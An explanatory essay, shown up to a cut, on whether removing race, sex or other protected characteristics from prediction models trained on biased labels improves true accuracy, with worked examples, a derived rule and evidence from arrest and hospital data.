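# Dropping protected characteristics from models trained on biased data

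## What it means to drop a characteristic, and how training data can be biased

Employers, banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help decide whom to interview, lend to, treat or release. These models learn from records of past cases. If the records are biased against a group, a model can repeat that bias in new decisions. An obvious remedy is to withhold race, sex or whatever trait is at issue from the model. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness and usually conclude that it does not work, though some recent evidence is more favorable.

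Protected characteristics are traits for which the law restricts unequal treatment, and the list varies by country. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) compares several of these lists. Britain's Equality Act covers age, sex, race, disability, religion and sexual orientation, among others, while American statutes also cover veteran status and genetic information.

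### A hiring model with and without sex

Suppose a firm wants to know which applicants would do a job well, and has files on its past employees. Each file lists the person's years of experience, test score and sex, which are the inputs, or features. It also includes a supervisor's rating after one year, "good" or "not good", which is the label. Training means searching for a rule that turns the inputs into numbers close to the labels. A new applicant has no label yet, so the firm uses the rule to predict it, for example as a 70% chance of a "good" rating. The firm might then interview everyone at 60% or above.

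A common rule of this kind is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. If sex is an input, its weight shifts every woman's total by the same amount relative to an otherwise identical man's. A model that takes the protected characteristic as an input is an aware model. To get a blind model, the firm deletes the column and trains again. This differs from setting the weight to zero in the finished model, because retraining lets the other weights change. The deletion guarantees only that two applicants who match on every remaining input get the same prediction. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this property anti-classification.

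Suppose the firm has records of 100 past employees with identical experience and test scores, 60 men and 40 women. Supervisors rated 42 of the men (70%) and 20 of the women (50%) "good". An aware model that fits these records perfectly predicts 0.70 for a man with that experience and score, and 0.50 for a woman. A blind model has the same inputs for both, so it predicts the overall rate of 62 out of 100, or 0.62. If the firm's cut-off is 0.60, it would reject these women using the aware model but accept them using the blind one.

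The blind prediction is always an average of this sort. Write Y′ for the label, A for sex and X for the other inputs. Then, for models that fit the records perfectly,

E[Y′ | X] = Σₐ P(A = a | X) · E[Y′ | X, A = a]

The weights in the average are the shares of men and women among people with those inputs, which can vary with the inputs. Suppose 90% of files that mention a career break belong to women, and supervisors still rate men at 70% and women at 50%. The blind prediction for someone with a career break falls to 0.52, although no supervisor marked anyone down for the break. The career break has become a proxy, an input that carries information about the protected characteristic.

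### Three faults in the records

The firm wants to predict how good someone's work will be (the true outcome), but it has a supervisor's opinion of the work (the recorded label). If supervisors rate women lower than men who work equally well, the data suffer from label bias, a systematic gap between recorded label and true outcome that differs between groups or places. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives the two standard examples. Courts want to predict offending but have data on arrests, and hospitals want to predict medical need but have data on spending. The gap is usually hard to measure, but sometimes there is an independent measure of the true outcome. The paper cites work by Cai and others, who used mobile phone movements to estimate how fast people drove and found that speeding tickets were still issued at different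 rates in different neighbourhoods after they allowed for actual speeding.

Labels are biased under that definition only if their errors are systematic. A careless supervisor whose errors are random for everybody adds noise to the labels but doesn't bias them toward either sex.

Inputs can be faulty too, even when the labels are sound. A file that counts only paid employment will understate the experience of someone who spent six years doing unpaid bookkeeping for a family business, and if more women than men have such a history, "years of experience" is a worse measure for women. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about criminal records. If police record arrests differently across racial groups, a past arrest may predict differently in each group. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) explains why a similar fault is hard to detect in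 residents' complaints to city government. A district with few complaints may have few problems, or its residents may seldom complain, and it is impossible to tell which from the complaints alone. The same kind of record can be faulty both as an input and as a label, since past arrests are commonly used to predict future arrests.

The remaining fault is that the firm has ratings only for people it hired. Such data have selective labels, meaning that an earlier decision-maker chose whose outcomes would be observed. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that a model trained on data selected by a prejudiced manager can favour the group the manager was prejudiced against. Suppose the manager relies partly on an interview impression that never enters the file, and demands a stronger impression from women than from men. The women hired are then unusually good in a way the file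 does not show. A model trained on the performance of past hires learns that women with a given file do very well, and it overrates the next female applicant. The model favours women more as the manager's prejudice increases. Rambachan and Roth, whose own examples concern race, call this bias reversal.

The same manager's records can bias a model in either direction, depending on which label the firm picks. If the firm trains the model to predict the manager's hiring decisions, or counts every rejected applicant as a failure, the model inherits the manager's prejudice. The proof also assumes that the firm measures performance without bias. If the manager sets a higher bar for women and the supervisor then underrates the women who clear it, the two errors have opposite effects, and the theorem does not establish which is larger. In the basic version of the argument, the model is aware, so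 it can learn about each group separately, whereas a blind model would combine them.

### Two meanings of "accurate"

When labels are biased, a model's recorded accuracy can differ from its true accuracy. Recorded accuracy is how well its predictions match the recorded labels, and true accuracy is how well they match the true outcomes.

If 70% of the 60 men and 70% of the 40 women in the earlier example did good work, then the women's 50% reflects unfair ratings. The aware model is exactly right about the men and 20 points too low for the women, while the blind model, at 0.62, is 8 points too low for everybody. The average squared error over all 100 people is 0.016 for the aware model and 0.0064 for the blind one, so the blind model predicts the actual work more accurately. Measured against the supervisors' ratings, the aware model is more accurate, with an error of 0 compared with 0.0096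 for the blind model. If the supervisors instead judged fairly and only half of the women did good work, the aware model matches both the ratings and the actual work, and dropping sex only makes the predictions worse.

The files look identical in the two cases, so a firm that tests its models in the usual way, on ratings it held back from training, will prefer the aware model both times. This is a problem for much fairness research, which tests models the same way. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that researchers often concede that labels might be biased but rarely measure the bias. Kilbertus sees an inconsistency when researchers add a fairness constraint because they distrust the labels, then report lower accuracy on those same labels as a sacrifice made for fairness. Some of the reported loss may not be a real loss, because the labels themselves may be biased.

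### Measuring gaps between groups

Different measures of fairness can give conflicting results. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a firm, and 50 of each would do the job well. The firm interviews 40 men, 35 of whom would do well, and 25 women, 20 of whom would do well.

The selection-rate gap is the difference between groups in the share who receive the favourable decision, here 40% minus 25%, or 15 percentage points. Researchers call a gap of zero demographic parity or statistical parity. A zero gap does not by itself show that the decisions are fair, since a firm could reach it by interviewing the best quarter of the men and a random quarter of the women.

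An error-rate gap is the difference between two groups in how often the same kind of mistake is made. The firm overlooks 15 of the 50 good men (30%) and 30 of the 50 good women (60%), a gap of 30 percentage points. It also interviews 5 of the 50 weaker candidates of each sex, so there is no gap for that kind of mistake. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equal opportunity as a zero gap among people who merit the good outcome, and equalized odds as a zero gap in both kinds of mistake.

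A score is calibrated if its predictions match the actual rate of good outcomes in each group. Of the applicants with a prediction of 0.70, about 70% of the men and 70% of the women should have good outcomes. If 70% of the men and 80% of the women do, the score understates women's chances. Calibration is desirable, but a decision-maker acting in bad faith can easily achieve it. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants by postal district and ignores their income and credit history. If black and white residents of each district default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in districts with many defaults.

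Corbett-Davies and Goel review several proofs that calibration and equal error rates generally cannot both hold when the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. Anyone who claims that dropping sex made a model "fairer" therefore has to name both the measure and the label. The aware model that predicted 0.50 for women was perfectly calibrated to the supervisors' ratings, but it was 20 points off if those ratings were unfair. Error rates also depend on the label. The selection-rate gap uses no label, which Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, count in its favour where the labels are unreliable.

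### The rise and fall of fairness through unawareness

The idea of dropping protected characteristics has a precedent in American constitutional law, which treats government decisions that explicitly use race or sex as suspect. A model that uses neither seems to comply automatically. But American courts also recognized early that a rule can exclude people by race without mentioning race. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out many of its black employees and had little to do with the work. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court held the requirement illegal regardless of the company's motive.

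Computer scientists made the same discovery about data. *Discrimination aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) studied decision rules that software extracts from databases, using German credit records as a test. It showed that removing the discriminatory attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available. In redlining, the classic case, a lender can discriminate by race without using a race column by refusing applicants from neighbourhoods whose racial makeup is known.

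In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) listed kinds of discrimination that a fair classifier should prevent. One is discrimination based on redundant encoding, where other data reveal the protected characteristic. They explained how it defeats "fairness through blindness", the policy of ignoring sex or race. Their example is a social network profile. Deleting the field that states whom a man is interested in hides very little, because an informal study had found that the stated preferences of his male friends largely revealed his own. This can happen without anyone intending or noticing it. In 2016 Hardt and colleagues called the approach ineffective in a single sentence. A year later, *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) defined it formally, described it as a baseline and proposed a more elaborate approach.

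This shows that a blind model can discriminate. Whether an aware model trained on the same records would discriminate more is a separate question, which the early papers mostly did not address. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven datasets. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, switched some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable, and made the proxies stronger or weaker, then tested the models on unaltered data. Removing people did less harm than they had expected from the literature, while biased labels combined with proxies did far more. The classifiers were all blind, using only the unprotected features, so this experiment also leaves the question open.

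### The dispute

Those who defend dropping a characteristic argue first that the labels may be biased. If supervisors underrate women, sex helps predict the ratings because it predicts the supervisors' unfairness, and a model that uses sex learns that unfairness as though it were a fact about women. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show for features in general that adding one can improve accuracy on the recorded label while reducing accuracy on the true outcome, if the feature meets a condition on how it relates to both. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, make a different argument. They report that models without the characteristic had smaller gaps in selection rates than models with it and almost the same accuracy on the recorded labels, and they would put the burden of justification on whoever wants to include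 the characteristic. The argument from biased labels is weaker because it requires a belief about the true outcome, which the data seldom contain.

The critics reply that a model without the characteristic still uses its proxies. Some add that dropping the characteristic can introduce new errors where the groups really do differ. The critics also object that dropping it hides the result, because every gap defined above requires knowing which applicants are women, and a firm that has deleted sex from its files cannot compute any of them. This last objection applies more to deleting the data than to leaving it out of the model, since a firm can keep sex out of the inputs and still hold it in a separate file, only to check what the blind model does.

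## How a biased label turns the characteristic into a misleading signal

In a paper with Zanger-Tishler and Goel, Julian Nyarko disputes the usual case for keeping a protected characteristic, which is that extra information cannot make a prediction worse. According to that argument, the model becomes more accurate if the characteristic helps to predict the outcome, and if it doesn't, training gives it a weight near zero and accuracy doesn't suffer. Nyarko paraphrased this reasoning as "It can't hurt, right?" in Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024).

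The economist Charles Manski defends a version of the argument for medicine. Many doctors want to remove race from the formulas that estimate a patient's risk of disease, because they think using it perpetuates unequal care. In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, Manski (2021) replied that removing it would harm patients of all races. He thinks a prediction needs only a statistical association, so it doesn't matter whether race is biological or social, or whether it causes the disease. Doctors already ask whether a woman's mother or sisters had breast cancer, without knowing how much of the added risk comes from shared genes and how much from shared surroundings.

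Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, prove that knowing a patient's group cannot reduce average wellbeing. A doctor who knows the group can always make the same decision as one who doesn't. Suppose a treatment's side effects reduce every patient's wellbeing by one unit, while the treatment adds four units for those who have the disease. It is then worth giving to anyone whose risk is above 25%. If two groups of equal size have risks of 10% and 30%, a doctor who ignores the groups sees an average risk of 20% and treats nobody. A doctor who uses them treats the second group, and each patient in it gains 0.2 units on average (0.30 × 4 − 1). The first group loses nothing, because it goes untreated either way. Manski and colleagues cite a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good for the general result.

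But suppose that 20% of each group really has the disease, and that 10% and 30% are the rates of recorded diagnosis, because doctors miss cases in the first group and overdiagnose the second. The doctor who uses the groups still treats the second one, and each patient in it now loses 0.2 units on average (0.20 × 4 − 1). Manski and colleagues rule this case out by explicitly assuming that their illness variable accurately measures the health that matters to the patient, and is not a flawed label of the kind Obermeyer and others found in hospital spending data. Without that assumption, the proof shows only that the characteristic improves predictions of the recorded label.

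In *Healing the past, reimagining the present, investing in the future*, Briggs (2022) argued against Manski that race is not just another input, because it stands in for many social and economic conditions. I don't think this defeats Manski's argument, since family history also stands in for other things and still predicts well.

*What is the general Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) quotes a passage in which Briggs also doubted that racial data, and the ways medicine uses them, are free from bias. This doubt is more damaging, because biased records make predicting a diagnosis different from predicting a disease.

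### Two groups with the same true rate

A simpler version of the earlier hiring example has two groups of equal size and no other inputs. In each group, 60% of people would do the job well, but supervisors record success for 60% of the first group and only 40% of the second.

The aware model predicts 0.60 and 0.40, so its mean squared error against the true rates is (0² + 0.20²)/2 = 0.02. The blind model predicts 0.50 for everyone, which is 10 points too low for both groups, and its error is 0.01. Against the recorded rates, the errors are 0 and 0.01. (Comparing the predictions with individual successes and failures, instead of group rates, would add the same amount to both models' errors.)

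Dropping the characteristic halves the true error, but the blind model underrates the first group, which the aware model rated correctly. Whether decisions improve depends on how the firm uses the predictions. With a cut-off of 0.45, the firm would accept everyone using the blind model, but would wrongly reject the second group using the aware model. With a cut-off of 0.55, it would reject everyone using the blind model, including the first group, which it would have accepted using the aware model. If the firm instead fills a fixed number of places with the people who have the highest predictions, an error that is the same for everybody does no harm, and the blind model correctly ranks the two groups equally.

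The blind model's advantage also depends on the relative size of the groups. If the underrated group is a tenth of the applicants, the blind model predicts 0.58 for everyone, and its error is 0.0004, compared with 0.004 for the aware model. If the underrated group is nine tenths of the applicants, the blind model predicts 0.42 for everyone. Its error is then 0.0324, hardly better than the aware model's 0.036, and it also badly underrates the other group.

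Some researchers would rather replace the label than debate which inputs to use. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a 2021 guide by Obermeyer and others that Manski quotes in support of his position, advises developers to focus on what the algorithm predicts, because a biased label gives biased predictions whatever the inputs. Both models in this example are wrong, but one model's error is twice the other's, so the choice of inputs still matters to a firm that cannot get a better label.

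*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) has a parallel result about fairness, concerning whether people with the same predicted score have the same true rate of success in each group. Suppose that the firm also has test scores, that true success depends only on the test score, and that supervisors underrate the second group by 20 percentage points at every test score. Among people to whom the aware model gives 0.50, half of the first group would succeed, but 70% of the second group would. A single cut-off therefore holds the second group to a higher standard. If the groups are equally numerous at every test score, the blind model's predictions are 10 points too low for everybody, so a prediction of 0.50 means a 60% chance of success in both groups.

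Mhasawade and colleagues warn that trying to make a model fairer on a biased label, for example by fitting a separate model to each group, can directly create unfairness on the true outcome. But they also show that if the label is sound and the groups differ even when their other inputs match, a model may need the characteristic for its scores to mean the same thing in each group.

### The general theorem

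Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a result that covers any number of inputs. As before, Y′ is the recorded label, A the protected characteristic and X all the other inputs. Y is the true outcome. Both models learn from the recorded label:

Blind prediction: Ŷ_X = E[Y′ | X]

Aware prediction: Ŷ_XA = E[Y′ | X, A]

E[Y′ | X] is the average recorded label among people with the same X, and E[Y′ | X, A] is the average among people who also share the same A. Theorem 1 gives the difference between the two models' errors on the true outcome:

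E[(Ŷ_XA − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ_X − Y)²] = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, A)] − 2·E[Cov(Ŷ_XA, Y | X)]

The left side is the aware model's mean squared error minus the blind model's, so it is positive when dropping the characteristic helps. Var is the variance, which measures how widely values spread around their average. E[Var(Y′ | X)] is the variation left in the records once X is known, and E[Var(Y′ | X, A)] is the variation left once A is known as well. The first minus the second is how much adding A improves accuracy on the records, and it is never negative.

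Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Here it measures whether, among people with the same X, the aware model gives higher predictions to those who really have higher outcomes.

The gain in recorded accuracy has a plus sign in the equation, so it adds to the aware model's true error. Adding A spreads out the predictions for people who otherwise look the same, which increases the true error unless the predictions spread in the same direction as the true rates. In the two-group example, A improves recorded accuracy by 0.01, and the covariance is zero because both groups have the same true rate. The aware model's true error is therefore larger by exactly 0.01.

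The theorem needs almost no assumptions about how the records came to differ from the truth. It does assume that each model has learned the exact averages in the records, which real models only approximate.

Corollary 1 gives a simpler test for the case where the aware prediction is linear in the characteristic:

Ŷ_XA = f(X) + c·A

Here f can be any function of the other inputs, and c is a constant. If A is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, then c is the difference between the predictions for two people who match on everything else. The corollary compares two average covariances, E[Cov(Y′, A | X)] for the recorded outcomes and E[Cov(Y, A | X)] for the true outcomes. If they have opposite signs, or if the true covariance is zero, dropping A makes the model more accurate about the true outcome, provided that c is not zero. (If c is zero, the two models are identical.) Zanger-Tishler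 and colleagues prove this by showing that the covariance in the records equals c times the variance of A. Its sign therefore shows which group the aware model gives higher predictions, and the sign of the true covariance shows whether that group actually has higher outcomes.

The more-information argument holds for one kind of faulty label. Suppose Y′ = Y + S, where the error S is independent of both X and A. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding inputs then never reduces true accuracy. The average of S is the same for everybody, so it shifts every prediction equally and leaves the differences between people correct. If a supervisor scores at random around the truth, or marks everyone down by the same amount, the firm has no reason to drop sex from the model. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) reaches a similar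 conclusion for linear regression, where the harm comes from label errors correlated with the inputs or the true outcome.

### How large the bias must be

Corollary 1 does not cover the common case where the groups really differ and the records exaggerate the difference. An exact rule for this case follows from Theorem 1, although the paper does not state it.

Let c be the recorded difference between the two groups and t the true difference, in both cases among people with the same other inputs. Let p be the first group's share of those people. The aware model's predictions for the two groups differ by c, so their variance is p(1 − p)c². This is also the gain in recorded accuracy from adding A. The covariance between those predictions and the true outcome is p(1 − p)ct. Putting both into the theorem gives

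aware error − blind error = p(1 − p)(c² − 2ct) = p(1 − p)·c·(c − 2t)

Since p(1 − p) is positive whenever both groups are present, the sign depends only on c and t. Dropping the characteristic helps when c and t have opposite signs, or when c is more than twice as large as t. If c is exactly twice t, the two models are equally accurate.

If b is the part of the recorded difference that is due to bias, then c = t + b, and c² − 2ct equals b² − t². The aware model overstates the difference between the groups by b, while the blind model leaves the difference out and so understates it by t. The model with the smaller error is better, so dropping the characteristic helps when bias accounts for more than half of the recorded difference.

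Suppose the groups are again of equal size and the true success rates are 60% and 55%, so the true gap, t, is 5 points. If supervisors record rates of 60% and 40%, the recorded gap, c, is 20 points. That is more than twice t, so the firm should drop the characteristic. If they record 60% and 52%, c is 8 points, which is less than twice t, and the firm should keep it.

| True rates | Recorded rates | True difference (t) | Recorded difference (c) | Aware model's true error | Blind model's true error |
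|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 60% and 40% | 0 points | 20 points | 0.02000 | 0.01000 |
| 60% and 55% | 60% and 40% | 5 points | 20 points | 0.01125 | 0.00625 |
| 60% and 55% | 60% and 52% | 5 points | 8 points | 0.00045 | 0.00085 |

In the last row, the supervisors are still unfair to the second group, and the aware model underrates that group by 3 points. The blind model predicts 0.56 for everyone, which overrates the second group by 1 point and underrates the first by 4. A biased label is therefore not enough to justify dropping the characteristic. The bias has to be larger than the real difference that the blind model would ignore. If the records merely understate a real difference, keeping the characteristic is always more accurate.

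The rule also applies when supervisors give only "good" or "not good" ratings and are careless. Suppose they get 10% of ratings wrong, at random, in both groups. If the true rates of "good" are 70% and 50%, the recorded rates will be 66% and 50%. The recorded difference is 16 points instead of 20, but it still favors the same group and is less than twice the true difference, so the firm should keep the characteristic.

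The differences in the rule are those that remain after holding the other inputs fixed, and they can be much smaller than the raw gap between the groups. If men and women differ by 20 points in their ratings but by only 3 points among people with the same experience and test score, c is 3. The differences may also vary with the other inputs, perhaps because supervisors are unfair only to women with little experience. In that case the firm would need to average c(c − 2t) over the combinations of inputs, giving more weight to combinations where both groups are well represented.

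### Why equal arrest records can imply unequal offending

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when a past record is one of the inputs, a characteristic can easily be correlated with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Their example concerns neighbourhoods, but the reasoning also applies to race if police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct.

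Suppose police make an arrest for one in four offences in a heavily policed neighbourhood and one in ten in a lightly policed neighbourhood. Two people, one from each neighbourhood, both have two past arrests. The first has probably committed about 8 offences and the second about 20. If the average is 12 in both places and people tend to move halfway back towards it, we should expect about 10 future offences from the first person and 16 from the second. But at those arrest rates, we should expect 2.5 future arrests for the first person and 1.6 for the second. A model trained on arrests will therefore rate the first person as the greater risk, and a court that uses it to prevent offences will detain the person likely to commit fewer of them.

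Statisticians call the arrest record a collider, meaning a variable with two separate causes, in this case offending and policing. Even if the two are unrelated in the whole population, they become related among people with the same record, because the more heavily people are policed, the less offending it takes to produce that record.

The paper's own version is a set of linear equations. Let N be the level of policing in a person's neighbourhood, B₀ and B₁ the person's past and future offending, and R₀ and R₁ their past and future arrests:

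B₀ = βN + U₀

B₁ = βN + U₁

R₀ = αN + γB₀ + V₀

R₁ = αN + γB₁ + V₁

The number α is the effect of policing on arrests when offending is held constant, γ is the effect of offending on arrests, and β is the strength of the link between neighbourhood and offending. U₀ and U₁ are differences between individuals, and their covariance δ makes people who offended more in the past tend to offend more in the future. V₀ and V₁ represent chance variation. Each of the five main variables has mean 0 and variance 1. The court wants to predict B₁ but trains its models on R₁. One model uses only past arrests, and the other adds the neighbourhood.

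Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and let β vary. When β is 0, neighbourhood has no effect on offending. Their formulas then imply that, among people with the same arrest record, one extra unit of policing is associated with 0.37 units more future arrests and 0.08 units less future offending. The signs are opposite, so Corollary 1 applies. Adding the neighbourhood reduces the mean squared error on future arrests from 0.95 to 0.84, but raises the error on future offending from 0.98 to 1.14, which is worse than the 1.00 from predicting the average for everyone.

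As β rises, people in heavily policed neighbourhoods actually offend more, and this eventually outweighs the effect of holding the arrest record fixed. With these settings, the two signs remain opposite until β reaches about 0.09. By the twofold rule, leaving out the neighbourhood helps until β is about 0.38, almost as large as the effect of policing on arrests. The corollary alone therefore covers only a small part of the range in which the simpler model is better.

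The neighbourhood is still useful information. If the court could train on offending itself, the model would learn the correct negative weight for policing and so discount arrests from heavily policed places. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend including group membership for this reason when the past record is faulty but the label is accurate. In the arrest model, however, the label has the same fault as the past record.

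### The true difference is usually unknown

A firm or court can calculate c from its own data. It usually cannot calculate t, because that requires the true outcome. If it had the true outcome, it would have trained the model on that instead.

More of the same data will not help, since fair and unfair supervisors can produce identical files. When men and women with the same experience and test scores get different ratings, the cause may even be something relevant to the job that differs between the sexes and is missing from the files. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) warns that biased labels and omitted variables often cause indistinguishable problems in practice. It considers audits that change an applicant's gender in a file to see whether the model's score changes. The score can change even when the labels are fair, if the inputs omit a relevant feature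 correlated with gender.

Outside evidence can sometimes help show how much of a recorded difference between groups comes from bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare arrests for drug offences, where there is evidence of substantial racial bias, with arrests for violent crime. They cite work by Skeem and Lowenkamp, who found that the racial makeup of people arrested for violent offences roughly matches victims' reports and offenders' self-reports. This suggests that bias accounts for a smaller share of the recorded difference for violent crime, though the evidence concerns racial groups as a whole, not people with the same age and criminal record. In lending, label bias may hardly arise, since a missed payment is the event the bank wants to predict.

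Another option is to measure the true outcome for a small sample. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues point out that a sample too small to train a model may still be large enough to compare models with different inputs. Under the twofold rule, if the recorded difference is 20 points, the firm only needs to know whether the true difference is above or below 10. With success rates near 60%, an independent review of about 200 matched people from each group would estimate the true difference to within about 10 points, which would be just enough if the true difference were zero. If the recorded difference is 8 points, the threshold is 4, and the firm would need about 1,200 people from each group. The reviewers would also have to be free of the supervisors' bias.

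Where nobody can observe the true outcome, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions and checking whether the choice of inputs changes. They do this with felony arrests from an American county. Whether to drop or keep the characteristic then depends on which assumptions are plausible, and specifically on whether bias explains more than half of the recorded difference.

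## Tests on arrest records and medical data

### Felony arrests with simulated offending

The county's data cover 25,918 felony arrests between 2013 and 2019 of people recorded as Black or non-Hispanic white. They include later arrests but not later offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict rearrest. One used only age and the number of past arrests, like many risk scores in common use. The other also used location, coded as whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

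To judge the models on offending, they had to simulate it. They assumed that each person offends again with probability

P = logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ)

The function logit⁻¹ converts the total to a probability, as in logistic regression. Z is 1 for an arrest in a heavily policed district and 0 for any other. ρ sets how much more or less likely a person from a heavily policed district is to offend than someone of the same age and record from elsewhere. The numbers other than ρ roughly match those from a regression of actual rearrests on age and past arrests. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the formula gives a 43% chance of offending outside the heavily policed districts. Inside them, the chance is 67% if ρ is 1 and 21% if ρ is −1.

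Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared the models by AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks people. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who offended again than to a randomly chosen person who did not, so guessing scores 50%. The model without location had the higher AUC when ρ was negative, and the model with location did better only once ρ was sufficiently positive. This is roughly what we would expect from the twofold rule, although that rule concerns squared error, not ranking.

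The conclusion therefore depends on ρ, which nobody has measured. It could be negative because, as noted earlier, people in heavily policed places build up the same record with fewer offences. It could be positive if police patrol those places because the people there offend more. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle by Beckett and others, who used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Beckett and others found that the concentration of police in certain parts of the city led to higher arrest rates for Black people than for white people who did the same thing. This makes a negative ρ more believable for drug offences, but doesn't establish its size.

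The exercise is weak evidence about race. Neither model used race, so the comparison applies to race only by analogy, and the researchers chose how, if at all, simulated offending was linked to location.

### A hospital algorithm that already left race out

Medical records are more informative because they cover patients' illnesses as well as their spending. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to fill places in "high-risk care management" programmes. These programmes give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments, which is expensive, so places are scarce. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider it for other patients above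 the 55th percentile.

The algorithm took a year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, and predicted the patient's total medical spending the following year. Its developers deliberately excluded race.

Obermeyer and colleagues followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients and found that the algorithm predicted spending well for both races. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

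Both results can hold because hospitals spend about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as difficulty with transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudice. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. The patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

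To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer allocation by replacing the healthiest white patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients near the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Black and white patients with the same score from this blind model went on to cost about the same, so race could have added little to its predictions of cost. A model that used race would probably have ranked patients in much the same order.

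Changing the label made a large difference. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, but each to predict a different outcome. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| What the model predicts | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
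| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on illness selected nearly twice the share of Black patients as the one trained on total spending. It was worse at finding expensive patients, which is a drawback only if the programme is meant to find them.

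The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with spending cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Neither version used race, so the whole improvement came from changing the label.

Doctors, who could see more than the score, corrected little of the bias. The enrolled patients were 19.2% Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn the same number of patients at random from each score level, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted illness at each level.

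A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. It includes only diagnosed conditions, so it may miss illnesses in patients with poor access to care. If this affects Black patients more, the study understates the gap.

### Dropping past spending along with race

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested whether a hospital with no usable label except spending could still do better by choosing its inputs more carefully. They used the dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues released publicly. To protect patients, it contains artificial records, generated so that the relationships between variables approximate those in the real records.

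The researchers trained two models to predict the next year's spending. The larger used 150 inputs covering sex, race, age, current health and past spending. The smaller used 128 inputs covering only current health. They then compared how well the models identified patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Regardless of how many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more of these high-need patients and more Black patients.

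Two patients with the same diagnoses illustrate the likely reason. One spent half as much last year because she couldn't take time off work for appointments. A model given past spending will predict lower costs for her next year and rank her lower. A model given only the diagnoses will rank the two patients equally, which is right for a programme meant for the sick.

This is the best evidence so far that leaving out inputs can improve true accuracy, because the data include a measure of illness that is separate from the label. But the comparison removes 22 inputs at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of race. Past spending probably matters most, since it is nearly the same quantity as the label. The commercial algorithm supports this explanation, as it used past costs, left out race and was still biased. Removing age may even have reduced accuracy, since older people tend to be sicker,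 but the gain from removing past spending would have hidden that loss.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues conclude more broadly that inputs with no direct bearing on the risk often improve predictions of the true outcome very little, and that they raise the chance of making those predictions worse. On this view, a hospital should be at least as wary of using a patient's bill from the previous year as of using race.

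### Removing race alone

Medical researchers have run a number of tests in which they removed only race. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a review for an American government agency, covers 44 studies of ways to reduce racial bias in healthcare algorithms. Researchers removed race from the algorithms in 24 of those studies.

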